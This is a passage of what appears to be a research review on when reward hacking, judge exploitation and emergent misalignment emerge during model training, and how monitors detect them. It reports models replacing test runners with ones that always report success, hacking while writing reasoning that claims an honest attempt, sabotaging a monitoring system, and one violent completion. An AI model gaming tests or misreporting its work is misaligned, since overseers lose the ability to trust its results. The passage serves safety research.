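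Earlier training can also make a model more likely to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and a test file that they could edit. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning began without fine-tuning first. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 example answers, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several of these models went from almost no cheating to exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%, although Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. Three smaller models began cheating earlier when a higher proportion of the examples contained cheating.

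### How much identical runs differ

To measure the variation between repeats, Deng and colleagues randomly split the ten Qwen3-4B runs in each of eight set-ups into two groups of five. They used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average. The error was 9% when easy exercises came first and 45% when the exercises most prone to hacking came last. The set-up with the low learning rate had an error of zero, and the average without it is 27%.

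Single runs vary more than medians of five. If onsets follow a bell curve, an average error of 27% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 44% for single runs. With a typical onset at step 100, about a third of runs would then have their onset before step 56 or after step 144. The range of 80 to 100 steps in the original benchmark is much narrower, but it comes from a few runs and uses a different threshold.

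The wait for the first attempt can't explain this much variation, since it would average only four or five steps at the benchmark's starting frequency. Chance also determines whether the early attempts succeed and which exercises they occur on. The exercise may matter because Deng and colleagues estimate that hacking some exercises encourages hacking elsewhere much more than hacking others.

### Simulating the onset before training

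That estimate comes from SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict the onset without training the model in question. For each exercise it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, in the form of log-odds. One simulated training step works like this:

1. The simulator takes the exercises scheduled for that step and draws answers at random from their current probabilities.
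2. It computes the advantage of each answer, as GRPO does.
3. It shifts the log-odds of every exercise, including those not scheduled, by amounts fitted to real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then ran 100 simulations of each of the larger model's eight set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs. Even a perfect forecast would have shown some error, because the median of the five runs used for checking also varies by chance. The simulator's ranking of the set-ups by onset was also more accurate than a ranking based on five real runs of each.

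It was less impressive at predicting early onsets, which matter most for safety. For the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, its average penalty was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs in three of the eight set-ups.

The ten small runs took 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. But the simulator also needs the starting probabilities for each exercise, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 exercises. That is about a million answers, about 20 times as many as in a 200-step training run with 256 answers per step. Once a developer has generated them, though, simulating another order of exercises takes almost no compute. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four new orders, which delayed the onset in real training by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

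All of this requires a known loophole and a reliable way to label hacks. A developer with both could usually repair the tests instead, though Deng and colleagues argue that repairs become harder as training environments grow more complex.

### Questions that reveal the hack early

Identical runs start hacking at very different times, so a developer would also want a warning during the run. Beigi and colleagues (June 2026) looked for one by questioning the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming exercises with incomplete tests, which the model could pass by cheating in any of three ways, such as returning an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer.

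At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked three questions about each. Two other language models scored its replies. The scores rose in stages, all before hacking became common:

| Measure | Step at which it crossed its threshold |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution really solves the exercise | 27 |
| Predicting whether limited tests would accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how it could pass the tests but fail the exercise | 103 |
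| Hacking in at least 25% of answers, in two evaluations in a row | 164 |

The researchers combined the three scores into the share of known hacks for which the model gave good replies to all three questions. This share passed 35% at about step 124, which gives the 40-step lead. A lower threshold would have made the lead longer.

Data from 200 checkpoints saved before hacking became sustained give better evidence that the score can predict what happens in a particular run, which a lead between two average curves doesn't show. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in under 5% of its answers, the rate 20 steps later averaged 37% if the combined score was high and 5% if it was low. When the score was low but the model already hacked in 15–30% of its answers, the later rate averaged 25%, still below the 37% for high-scoring checkpoints with almost no hacking.

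The score reflects what the model can work out about the tests, not whether it will exploit them. At step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones for one copy of the model. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps, but the combined score stayed around 73%. A developer relying on the score alone would have had a false alarm for as long as the complete tests stayed in place. The alarm was still partly warranted, because when the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

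Reading the model's written reasoning would have missed about a third of the understanding of exploits that the questions brought out. Measurements of the model's internal activity crossed their thresholds at steps 22, 43 and 96, a few steps before the answers did. But these measurements were also retrospective, because the researchers derived them from a checkpoint at step 200.

The questions also require example hacks. EleutherAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the probability that a model will produce a particular exploit before it does so. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but the exploits that emerged later could be correctly identified from their trend. EleutherAI cautions that the method still needs testing in real reinforcement-learning runs.

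### How long the climb takes

Deng and colleagues report statistics only for the onset at 50%, which can't show how long the climb took. Their step-by-step recordings would be enough to measure this precisely.

Hacking rates at two points in a run allow a rough estimate. Suppose hacking follows the S-shaped curve from the keyword experiment but levels off at a ceiling c. Then

ln(p / (c − p))

rises by a constant amount r per step, and the width is again 4.39/r. Beigi and colleagues give a ceiling of about 65% for their model. For Qwen3-4B, the final 79% is a reasonable substitute.

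| Model | Hacking rates | Estimated width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09% at the start, 24.2% at step 80 | 59 steps |
| Qwen3-4B, continued with a low learning rate | 24.2% at step 80, 53.4% around step 115 | 100 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, average of several runs | 25% at step 164, 40% at step 180 | 75 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, checkpoints with a high combined score | Under 5%, then 37% after 20 steps | At most 32 steps |

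The first estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that hacking grew just as fast while it was rare. The same two points give a width of about 15 steps under the square-root rule, which describes GRPO in the simplest theory. The second estimate comes from a run that Li and colleagues continued without any measures against hacking, at a quarter of the original benchmark's learning rate. If growth is proportional to the learning rate, the width at the full rate would be about 25 steps. So the climb probably takes between 15 and 60 steps for Qwen3-4B.

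The two estimates for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B differ mainly because of averaging across runs. Even if hacking jumped instantly in every run, the average curve would take 77 steps to climb if the jumps' timing had a standard deviation of 30 steps. The climb in a single run is therefore probably closer to 32 steps than to 75. Smoothing a single curve also makes the climb look longer. Khalifa and colleagues plot rolling averages, and a 20-step rolling average would make an instant jump appear to take 16 steps.

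If these estimates are about right, the step at which hacking takes off in Qwen3-4B differs between identical runs by more steps than the climb takes. A developer therefore can't use the onset in one run to schedule a few closely spaced tests in the next.

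## Exploiting a biased judge

Developers can't check medical advice or an essay with a test suite as they can a program, so they often use a second language model, the judge, to score each answer. The model in training can then learn to get high scores from the judge without answering well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known bias in the judge so they could tell when the exploitation began. It began between steps 68 and 478, and some runs never showed it. Detailed figures are published for only one run in which exploitation rose quickly, and there it took about 44 steps to spread after it began.

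### A rubric and a planted bonus

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for plain language. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but asks nothing gets a reward of 0.7.

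With an ordinary judge, a rising score can mean better answers or better exploitation of the judge's weaknesses. The environment that Wang and colleagues built, called CHERRL, separates the two by using two judges:

reward = quality score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge scores the answer against the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other looks only for one irrelevant feature and sets the bonus to 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tried four such features:

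- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free".
- **Tone:** a polite or reassuring ending.
- **Self-praise:** a remark that the answer meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a rigid three-part structure.

Self-praise also occurs when no one has deliberately set up a reward for it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports it as a form of reward hacking in its own training and counters it by taking part of the reward from a rule-based check that the judge's biases can't affect.

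Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (instructions with constraints on the answer). Six of the eight combinations led to hacking. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

### Dating the onset

The onset rule has two conditions, and both must hold at the same step, after averaging over five steps:

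1. The average reward exceeds the average quality score by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
2. At least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the high-scoring answers contain the shortcut, according to a pattern-matching program.

Three thresholds for the first condition and four for the second make 12 pairs, and each pair gives a candidate onset. The published onset is the most common candidate, or the earliest of the most common candidates if there is a tie. The interval runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

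| Run | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The intervals show how much the onset depends on the choice of threshold. They don't measure the width of the change, because all the thresholds lie near the bottom of the climb. The quality score cancels out of the reward gap, so the gap equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. Gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 therefore mean that 16% and 24% of answers earn it.

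In the HealthBench lexical run, the shortcut first reached 20% of answers at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The log-odds therefore grew by about 0.1 per step, as steadily as in the simplest model of the keyword experiment. If nearly all answers eventually contained the phrase, this rate implies a width of about 44 steps. On that curve, the share passes 16% at step 90 and 24% at step 95. These steps almost exactly match the published interval, which is four steps long and so covers only about a tenth of the transition.

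The same calculation is less accurate for a repeat of this run with a bonus of 0.3, where it puts the interval about 13 steps too late. The pattern-matching program and the biased judge probably don't always count the same answers. In another repeat, with a bonus of 1.0, the interval lasted 11 steps instead of four, although the rise from 20% to 60% took about as long as before (20 steps instead of 18).

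Signs of the shortcut also appear before the onset. Two researchers rated high-scoring answers without knowing which step they came from. In four of the six runs, they found at least a weak form of the shortcut in 90% or more of the answers sampled 10 to 30 steps before the interval. However, they knew what to look for, and someone who didn't would have little reason to be alarmed by a polite ending to a medical answer.

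### Why some biases take longer to find

Wang and colleagues call the speed at which a model finds a bias the bias's "discoverability". They explain it by how strongly the shortcut is associated with good answers, which they measure with an odds ratio. If 20% of good answers contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 30% of poor answers do (odds of 0.43), the odds ratio is 0.25/0.43, or 0.58. Training already favours good answers, so it also reinforces a shortcut that often occurs in them. When a shortcut occurs mostly in poor answers, the reward for using it must first outweigh their lower quality scores.

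The table broadly supports this, since both self-praise runs have low odds ratios and very late onsets. But there is only one run for each of the six settings, and Deng and colleagues found that chance alone can move an onset a long way. The odds ratio also depends on the window used to calculate it. The format run's ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The second figure is about the same as the tone run's ratio, although the tone run's onset came more than 200 steps earlier. The tone run's 60-step window also ends only eight steps before its onset, so its ratio may partly reflect hacking that had already started.

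An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the shortcut is. Wang and colleagues use the shortcut's rarity to explain the two combinations without hacking, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Polite endings are unusual in answers to VerInstruct's instructions, and so are rigid three-part layouts in medical advice. The researchers suggest the model would have needed much longer to discover these bonuses.

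That is plausible, but these two runs can't confirm it. They show only that a biased judge doesn't always lead to hacking within a given amount of training, and the model might have started exploiting the bonus later. The VerInstruct self-praise run would also have looked safe if it had stopped at step 450.

Better evidence on rarity comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, who used flaws that judges already had. Some judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one will accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 kinds of such non-answers at different rates. For each kind they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples in a step:

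exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked the right pattern in only six. For the first pattern to take off, the onset was roughly

onset in steps = 281 / exposure^1.03

Halving the exposure therefore roughly doubles the delay. Rarity lengthens the delay more here than in the log-odds model with a constant growth rate, where halving a small starting frequency only adds a fixed number of steps.

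The formula helps interpret runs without hacking. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in three 300-step runs that started without the planted patterns. The original model had produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so its exposure was below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. At that level, the formula gives an onset after more than 10,000 steps. This is a long extrapolation, since no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. Still, 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence that a model will never exploit a flaw.

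Exposure isn't sufficient either, since patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few correct answers compete with the hack, as in the coding tasks.

The first hack can also be short-lived. In three of four further runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often began to spread rapidly 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by step 300. Lyu and colleagues tested the model every 10 steps. A developer who tested it every 100 steps could have missed the period when the first pattern dominated.

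### How fast the shortcut spreads

Wang and colleagues report that use of the shortcut increased "by at least 40%" within 100 steps after the onset in every hacking run except the format one. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The lexical run on HealthBench fits both readings, because its rate tripled from 20% to 60%, a rise of 40 points. The format run's smoothed rate was 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311, so it reached about 28% in the 100 steps after step 171. That is a relative increase of nearly 40% but a rise of only eight percentage points. Percentage points are the more likely meaning, because the format run is a clear exception only on that reading.

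Even then, the statement limits the widths only loosely. A rise from 20% to 60% in 100 steps would imply a width of about 245 steps, more than five times that of the HealthBench lexical run.

The format run is the clearest case of gradual hacking in these experiments. It took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, a rise that took about five steps in the HealthBench lexical run. If the log-odds kept growing at the same rate, the full width would be over 1,000 steps.

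Wang and colleagues attribute the slow climb to low exploitability, meaning that the model has difficulty carrying out this shortcut. They prompted Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature in 300 trials. It succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical feature, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that succeeds 66% of the time when asked to use the format could use it in far more than 30% of its answers. The three-part layout may also conflict with VerInstruct instructions that call for a different structure, which would lower the quality score.

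In repeats with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the larger bonuses sped up the lexical hack but evidently not the format, which reached 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. This fits the idea that the model's ability was the limit, but it would also fit a drift toward three-part answers that had little to do with the bonus. Counting three-part answers in a run without the bonus would help to separate these explanations.

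The published onset for format moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew. But a larger bonus produces a larger reward gap from the same share of answers, so the rule can give an earlier onset even when the behaviour hasn't changed.

Models also seem to exploit ordinary judges, which have no planted bias, gradually. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge grade separate test answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The 18 tests between the peak and step 600 were enough to follow the decline.

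In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. In a medical run with a weak judge, the share of these that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. The curves may be smooth because an ordinary judge has many small weaknesses. Even if the model learned to exploit each one abruptly, the total would rise slowly.

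### Locating the onset from training logs

Outside an experiment, nobody has a separate record of the bonus, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches for the onset using only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses the shortcut, counts how often it appears at intermediate steps, and then searches more closely where the count rises.

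Using the model Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, or about eight without the format run. Four of the six fell inside the published intervals, and the other two were five and six steps too early. For the format run, it chose step 383, 82 steps after the published onset but still inside that run's long interval. These estimates summarise repeated trials, so a single search could do worse.

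Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on which model it used. In the worst case, it placed the onset of self-praise 302 steps too early. A simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, without seeing the scores, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

All six logs contained a hack, so these results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also examined the logs after training had ended, when it could compare early answers with late ones full of the shortcut. That comparison isn't enough by itself to find the onset. In one trial with a different model, the agent looked at little besides the first and last steps of the VerInstruct lexical run and put the onset at step 631, which was 515 steps too late.

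The log still contained the intermediate answers. A developer who keeps the answers from every step therefore has a record of how any visible shortcut spread, even if no one saved the weights during that time. To stop the hack in time, an agent would have to recognise it from the early part of that record alone.

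## Misalignment that spreads during fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves harmfully in unrelated situations. Logs of the model's training answers can't show this change, because it affects only answers to questions outside the training data. In the fine-tuning experiment with the most closely spaced tests, harmful answers began at about step 15 and scored high by step 20. Some other models changed after fewer steps, some took longer and many showed no consistent change. Experiments with reinforcement learning have given conflicting results on whether the change happens at all.

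### From insecure code to threats

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on answers to programming requests. They trained one copy on secure code and the other on code with hidden security holes. Both copies then completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship". The other wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun", then described shooting the person.

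One explanation, from OpenAI's *emergent misalignment*, is that a language model can act like many types of people, and that training on bad answers brings out a careless or misleading one. OpenAI found an internal pattern that becomes more active when the misaligned behaviour appears. Strengthening this pattern made a model less aligned, and weakening it made a model more aligned.

### Testing every two steps

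Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps of fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data were 9,986 medical examples and 7,444 maths examples, each in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. They did one run for each version of each dataset, six in total, with 210 to 281 checkpoints per run.

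Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers from 0 to 100 on two traits: "evil", meaning that the model tries to harm or manipulate people, and hallucination, meaning that it makes up facts. In the medical runs with misaligned data, the scores developed like this:

| Point in training | Hallucination score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Already rising sharply | Not yet rising |
| Steps 14–16 | High or still rising | Starts to rise |
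| Step 20 | High or still rising | 30.88 with mild data, 47.03 with strong data |
| Peak | About 95, at checkpoints 10–30 | About 40, at checkpoints 15–40 |

The evil score stayed near zero in the runs with normal data.

Park and colleagues place the onset of evil answers at 3–4% of training, but it may have been slightly earlier. The medical runs probably lasted about 562 steps, because the medical dataset is 1.34 times as large as the maths dataset and 281 checkpoints are 1.34 times as many as 210. Steps 14–16 would then be just under 3% of the run. If each run went through its data once, the model had seen only about 250 to 285 examples by then.

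The climb seems to have been very short. The onset came only four to six steps before step 20, when the two evil scores averaged 39, close to the reported peak. Tests every two steps would give two or three measurements during the climb. But the slides don't state the threshold for the onset or the number of test questions, and each setting had only one run, so the climb's length could differ from this estimate by several steps.

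Park and colleagues suggest using hallucination as an early warning of malicious behaviour. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* puts hallucination's lead at 18–22 checkpoints, or 36–44 steps. But if hallucination started to rise at step 2 and evil answers at steps 14–16, the lead was only 12–14 steps.

The warning would also have been misleading in maths, where hallucination scores rose above 60 but evil scores never reached 1. The reported onset of evil answers at steps 160–186 therefore marks a tiny change.

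### Different models, different onsets

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with 128 examples per step. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs. Three others did so in one run. For each affected run, the researchers looked for the last safe checkpoint, at which the model was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code:

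| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the misalignment as emerging late. It did emerge after the models had mostly learned the coding task, but step 8 is only a fifth of the way through training. DeepSeek-V3.1 is larger than Park and colleagues' model and changed after fewer steps, but by step 8 it had trained on 1,024 examples, about four times as many as their model had when its harmful answers began.

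In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment worsened sharply after step 8, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how sharply. The paper gives their spacing as five steps, although every safe step in the table is a multiple of four. A "safe" checkpoint may also have already changed, but too little for the test to detect.

These runs give further reason to doubt that untruthfulness is a reliable early warning. In five of them, scores fell on both the alignment test and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Truthfulness fell first in one run, at the same checkpoint as alignment in another, and later in the other three. TruthfulQA differs from Park and colleagues' hallucination test, but a developer who monitored only TruthfulQA would usually have noticed the problem only after alignment had declined.

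The authors recommend stopping training before misalignment appears. In five of the seven runs, this would have kept at least 90% of the task performance. Early stopping worked less well with reckless medical advice, where all 12 models became misaligned before learning 90% of the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, also reports a close link between learning a narrow task and becoming harmful. They tried several learning-rate schedules on smaller models, and none made the answers much less harmful at the same training loss.

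The measured onset of misalignment depends on how researchers count misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that a misalignment rate changes with the judge, the threshold and the test questions, and can hide which behaviours have changed. Small tests also add random error. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked each checkpoint 72 questions and called it dangerous if over 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, it takes five misaligned answers to cross this threshold, so a single answer can move the onset to another checkpoint. The choice of judge mattered less in their experiment, since a second judge model agreed on which of the 36 finished models were dangerous.

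### A turn in the weights

Researchers have also looked for the transition inside the model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models with the smallest form of LoRA, which represents the change to a weight matrix with just two vectors. They reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned state, and used the direction in which these vectors moved as an internal measure. As Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe it, the measure compares a vector's position v at step t with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later:

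turn at step t = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. A spike therefore means training has changed direction.

The width of the spike is weak evidence of how fast the vector turned, because even an instant turn would produce a spike ten steps wide. Suppose a vector moves steadily in one direction, turns instantly by a right angle at step 200, then moves steadily in the new direction. The measure starts to rise after step 195 and returns to −1 at step 205, because the comparison includes the turn throughout that period.

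Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. The measure spiked near step 200, but the misalignment rate did not change with it. When they later trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is evidence against treating the spike as a general sign of misalignment, but it is not conclusive. Rao and colleagues tested behaviour at far fewer checkpoints than they saved, so they could have missed a brief match between the spike and the behaviour. They also compared the spike in the run with the smallest LoRA to behaviour in a run with a larger one, and the two runs could have changed at different times.

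Nghiem and colleagues used a broader internal measure in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they compared the model's internal activity when it was told to show the trait and when it was told to do the opposite. The difference gave a direction for that trait. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model's activity on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction, and used the seven measurements to predict its misalignment rate.

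The predictions were accurate but gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the predicted rate crossed the 6% threshold before the measured rate in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The method's main advantage is that a developer can check many checkpoints with little compute and run the full behavioural test only on the suspicious ones.

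With LoRA, the internal change took about 60 steps to build up, so tests every ten steps could follow it. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights, the change levelled off within ten steps, before they could measure any intermediate stage. The predictions also missed more of the dangerous checkpoints, about 22% compared with 2% in the LoRA runs.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

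Reinforcement learning can also produce broad misalignment. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models behaved badly in unrelated tests after learning to cheat on coding tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with openly available models and training code.

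In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing three ways to cheat, then on ordinary instructions, and finally on hard programming problems that allowed the same cheats. They measured hacking and misalignment at every saved checkpoint of one Olmo-7B run. These are the misalignment rates for the two Olmo-7B runs in this version:

| Test | First run | Second run |
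|---|---|---|
| Framing a colleague | 65% | 39% |
| Disrupting a monitoring system | 4% | 10% |
| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Standard emergent-misalignment questions | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The results differ so much between tests that the measured onset of misalignment would depend heavily on which test a developer chose. The published overall rate for the first run is 12.8%, which equals the sum of the four results divided by six. The average therefore apparently still includes two tests that the researchers had dropped, counting each as zero. The average of the four remaining tests is 19%.

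Hacking may not have caused all of the misalignment, even at the higher figure. A comparison run without the cheats also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the increase in the first run less certain. Across the other models and settings, hacking was common but misalignment was usually weak and inconsistent.

For those other runs, Golechha and colleagues tested for misalignment at only one checkpoint, which they picked by hand just after hacking peaked. They would have missed any misalignment that developed later or had already faded. Some models also learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt. This happened more often when training penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

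Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of coding tasks without first teaching the models how to cheat. Both models learned to hack, in some cases by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. They also hacked more often in some new environments. But they scored around zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted the monitoring system, as it had before training.

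Both models can become broadly misaligned, since ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples made them so. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a general tendency to behave badly. The missing documents could also matter, because reading about several cheats together might teach a model to treat cheating as a single character trait. Whatever the reason, the onset of hacking can't be used to date the onset of misalignment.

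### Behaviour that comes and goes

Hacking itself doesn't always last. In one of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo-32B runs, the model learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation for this. Correct solutions would have kept the reward up, so the model had not simply gone back to solving the tasks correctly when the reward collapsed.

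Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added an instruction that the model must never cheat. Hacking and reward both fell in response, then soon recovered. A test during the drop would have been falsely reassuring, as it would have been during the lull in Wu and Tang's coding runs.

Misalignment can also disappear quickly, though the evidence needs careful interpretation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a large drop in misalignment after 40 examples, or five steps, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid drop largely disappeared.

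A temporary behaviour is harder to catch than a lasting one because if one test misses it, it may be gone by the next. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are misaligned while the behaviour is present. A 72-question test then has about a 52% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. If the behaviour lasts through ten such tests, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 99.9%. If it is present during only one test, the chance stays at 52%, and if it appears and disappears between tests, the chance is zero.

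A behaviour that has disappeared is less worrying in the finished model, unless it can return, as the hacking did. To study it, a developer needs a record from when it was present. Answers saved during training can provide that record for hacking but not for emergent misalignment, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to write answers, so there may be none to save. A single bad test result between two good ones can also look like chance, and nobody can repeat the test without a checkpoint from that point in training.

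## How often models are saved and tested

Our knowledge of a brief change in a model depends on what the developer recorded while it happened. Training programs log a few numbers at every step, but developers save the weights far less often and run full safety tests less often still. The open models that researchers use to study training have published checkpoints that are 1,000 or more steps apart for most of the run. OpenAI once promised to run a safety test each time training compute doubled, but its current rules mostly tie tests to deployment.

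### Four separate schedules

A training program writes numbers such as the loss and the learning rate to a log at every step. In reinforcement learning it can also store the rewards and rollouts, which is how Deng and colleagues dated the onset of cheating to a single step. Logs take up little space, but they contain only what someone chose in advance to record.

Large runs sometimes crash, so the program also saves restart copies at regular intervals. A restart copy contains the weights and the state of the optimiser, which for the widely used Adam method is two more numbers per weight. Developers commonly delete older restart copies as new ones are saved, so a run could save its weights every 100 steps and still have only a handful of copies left at the end.

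Developers usually keep or publish checkpoints from only a small fraction of training steps, partly because of storage. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, which take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its 154 published checkpoints would therefore take up about 3.7 terabytes, while saving one at each of the 143,000 training steps would take about 3,400 terabytes.

Full safety evaluations are usually the least frequent because some need human experts or outside organisations. Evaluating saved checkpoints after training would show how a change developed, but too late to stop the run.

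### What the open models provide

Pythia's early checkpoints, at steps 1 to 512, fall between 2.1 million and 1.1 billion tokens into training. After step 1,000, checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, or 0.7% of the run.

Other open models have no such early series. The first OLMo checkpoint comes at step 1,000, and later ones follow every 1,000 steps. Aoyama and colleagues found the first checkpoint too late for studying induction heads. The number of tokens per step differs between versions of OLMo. In the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, it was about 2.1 million, so the first checkpoint comes after about 2 billion tokens.

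Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared that version with Pythia 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, of which about 1 billion process each token. Their first published checkpoints after the start of training are very different:

| Model | Tokens in the whole run | First published checkpoint | Share of training by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | Step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | 0.0007% |
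| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | Step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | 0.07% |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | Step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) | 0.4% |

OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its first checkpoint, so the public files can't show when they formed. Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Pythia has one checkpoint in that window, and OLMoE has none.

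Researchers who train their own models can choose a schedule to suit the question. Aoyama and colleagues trained each model on a billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints:

- at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens
- every million tokens from 1 million to 9 million
- every 10 million from 10 million to 90 million
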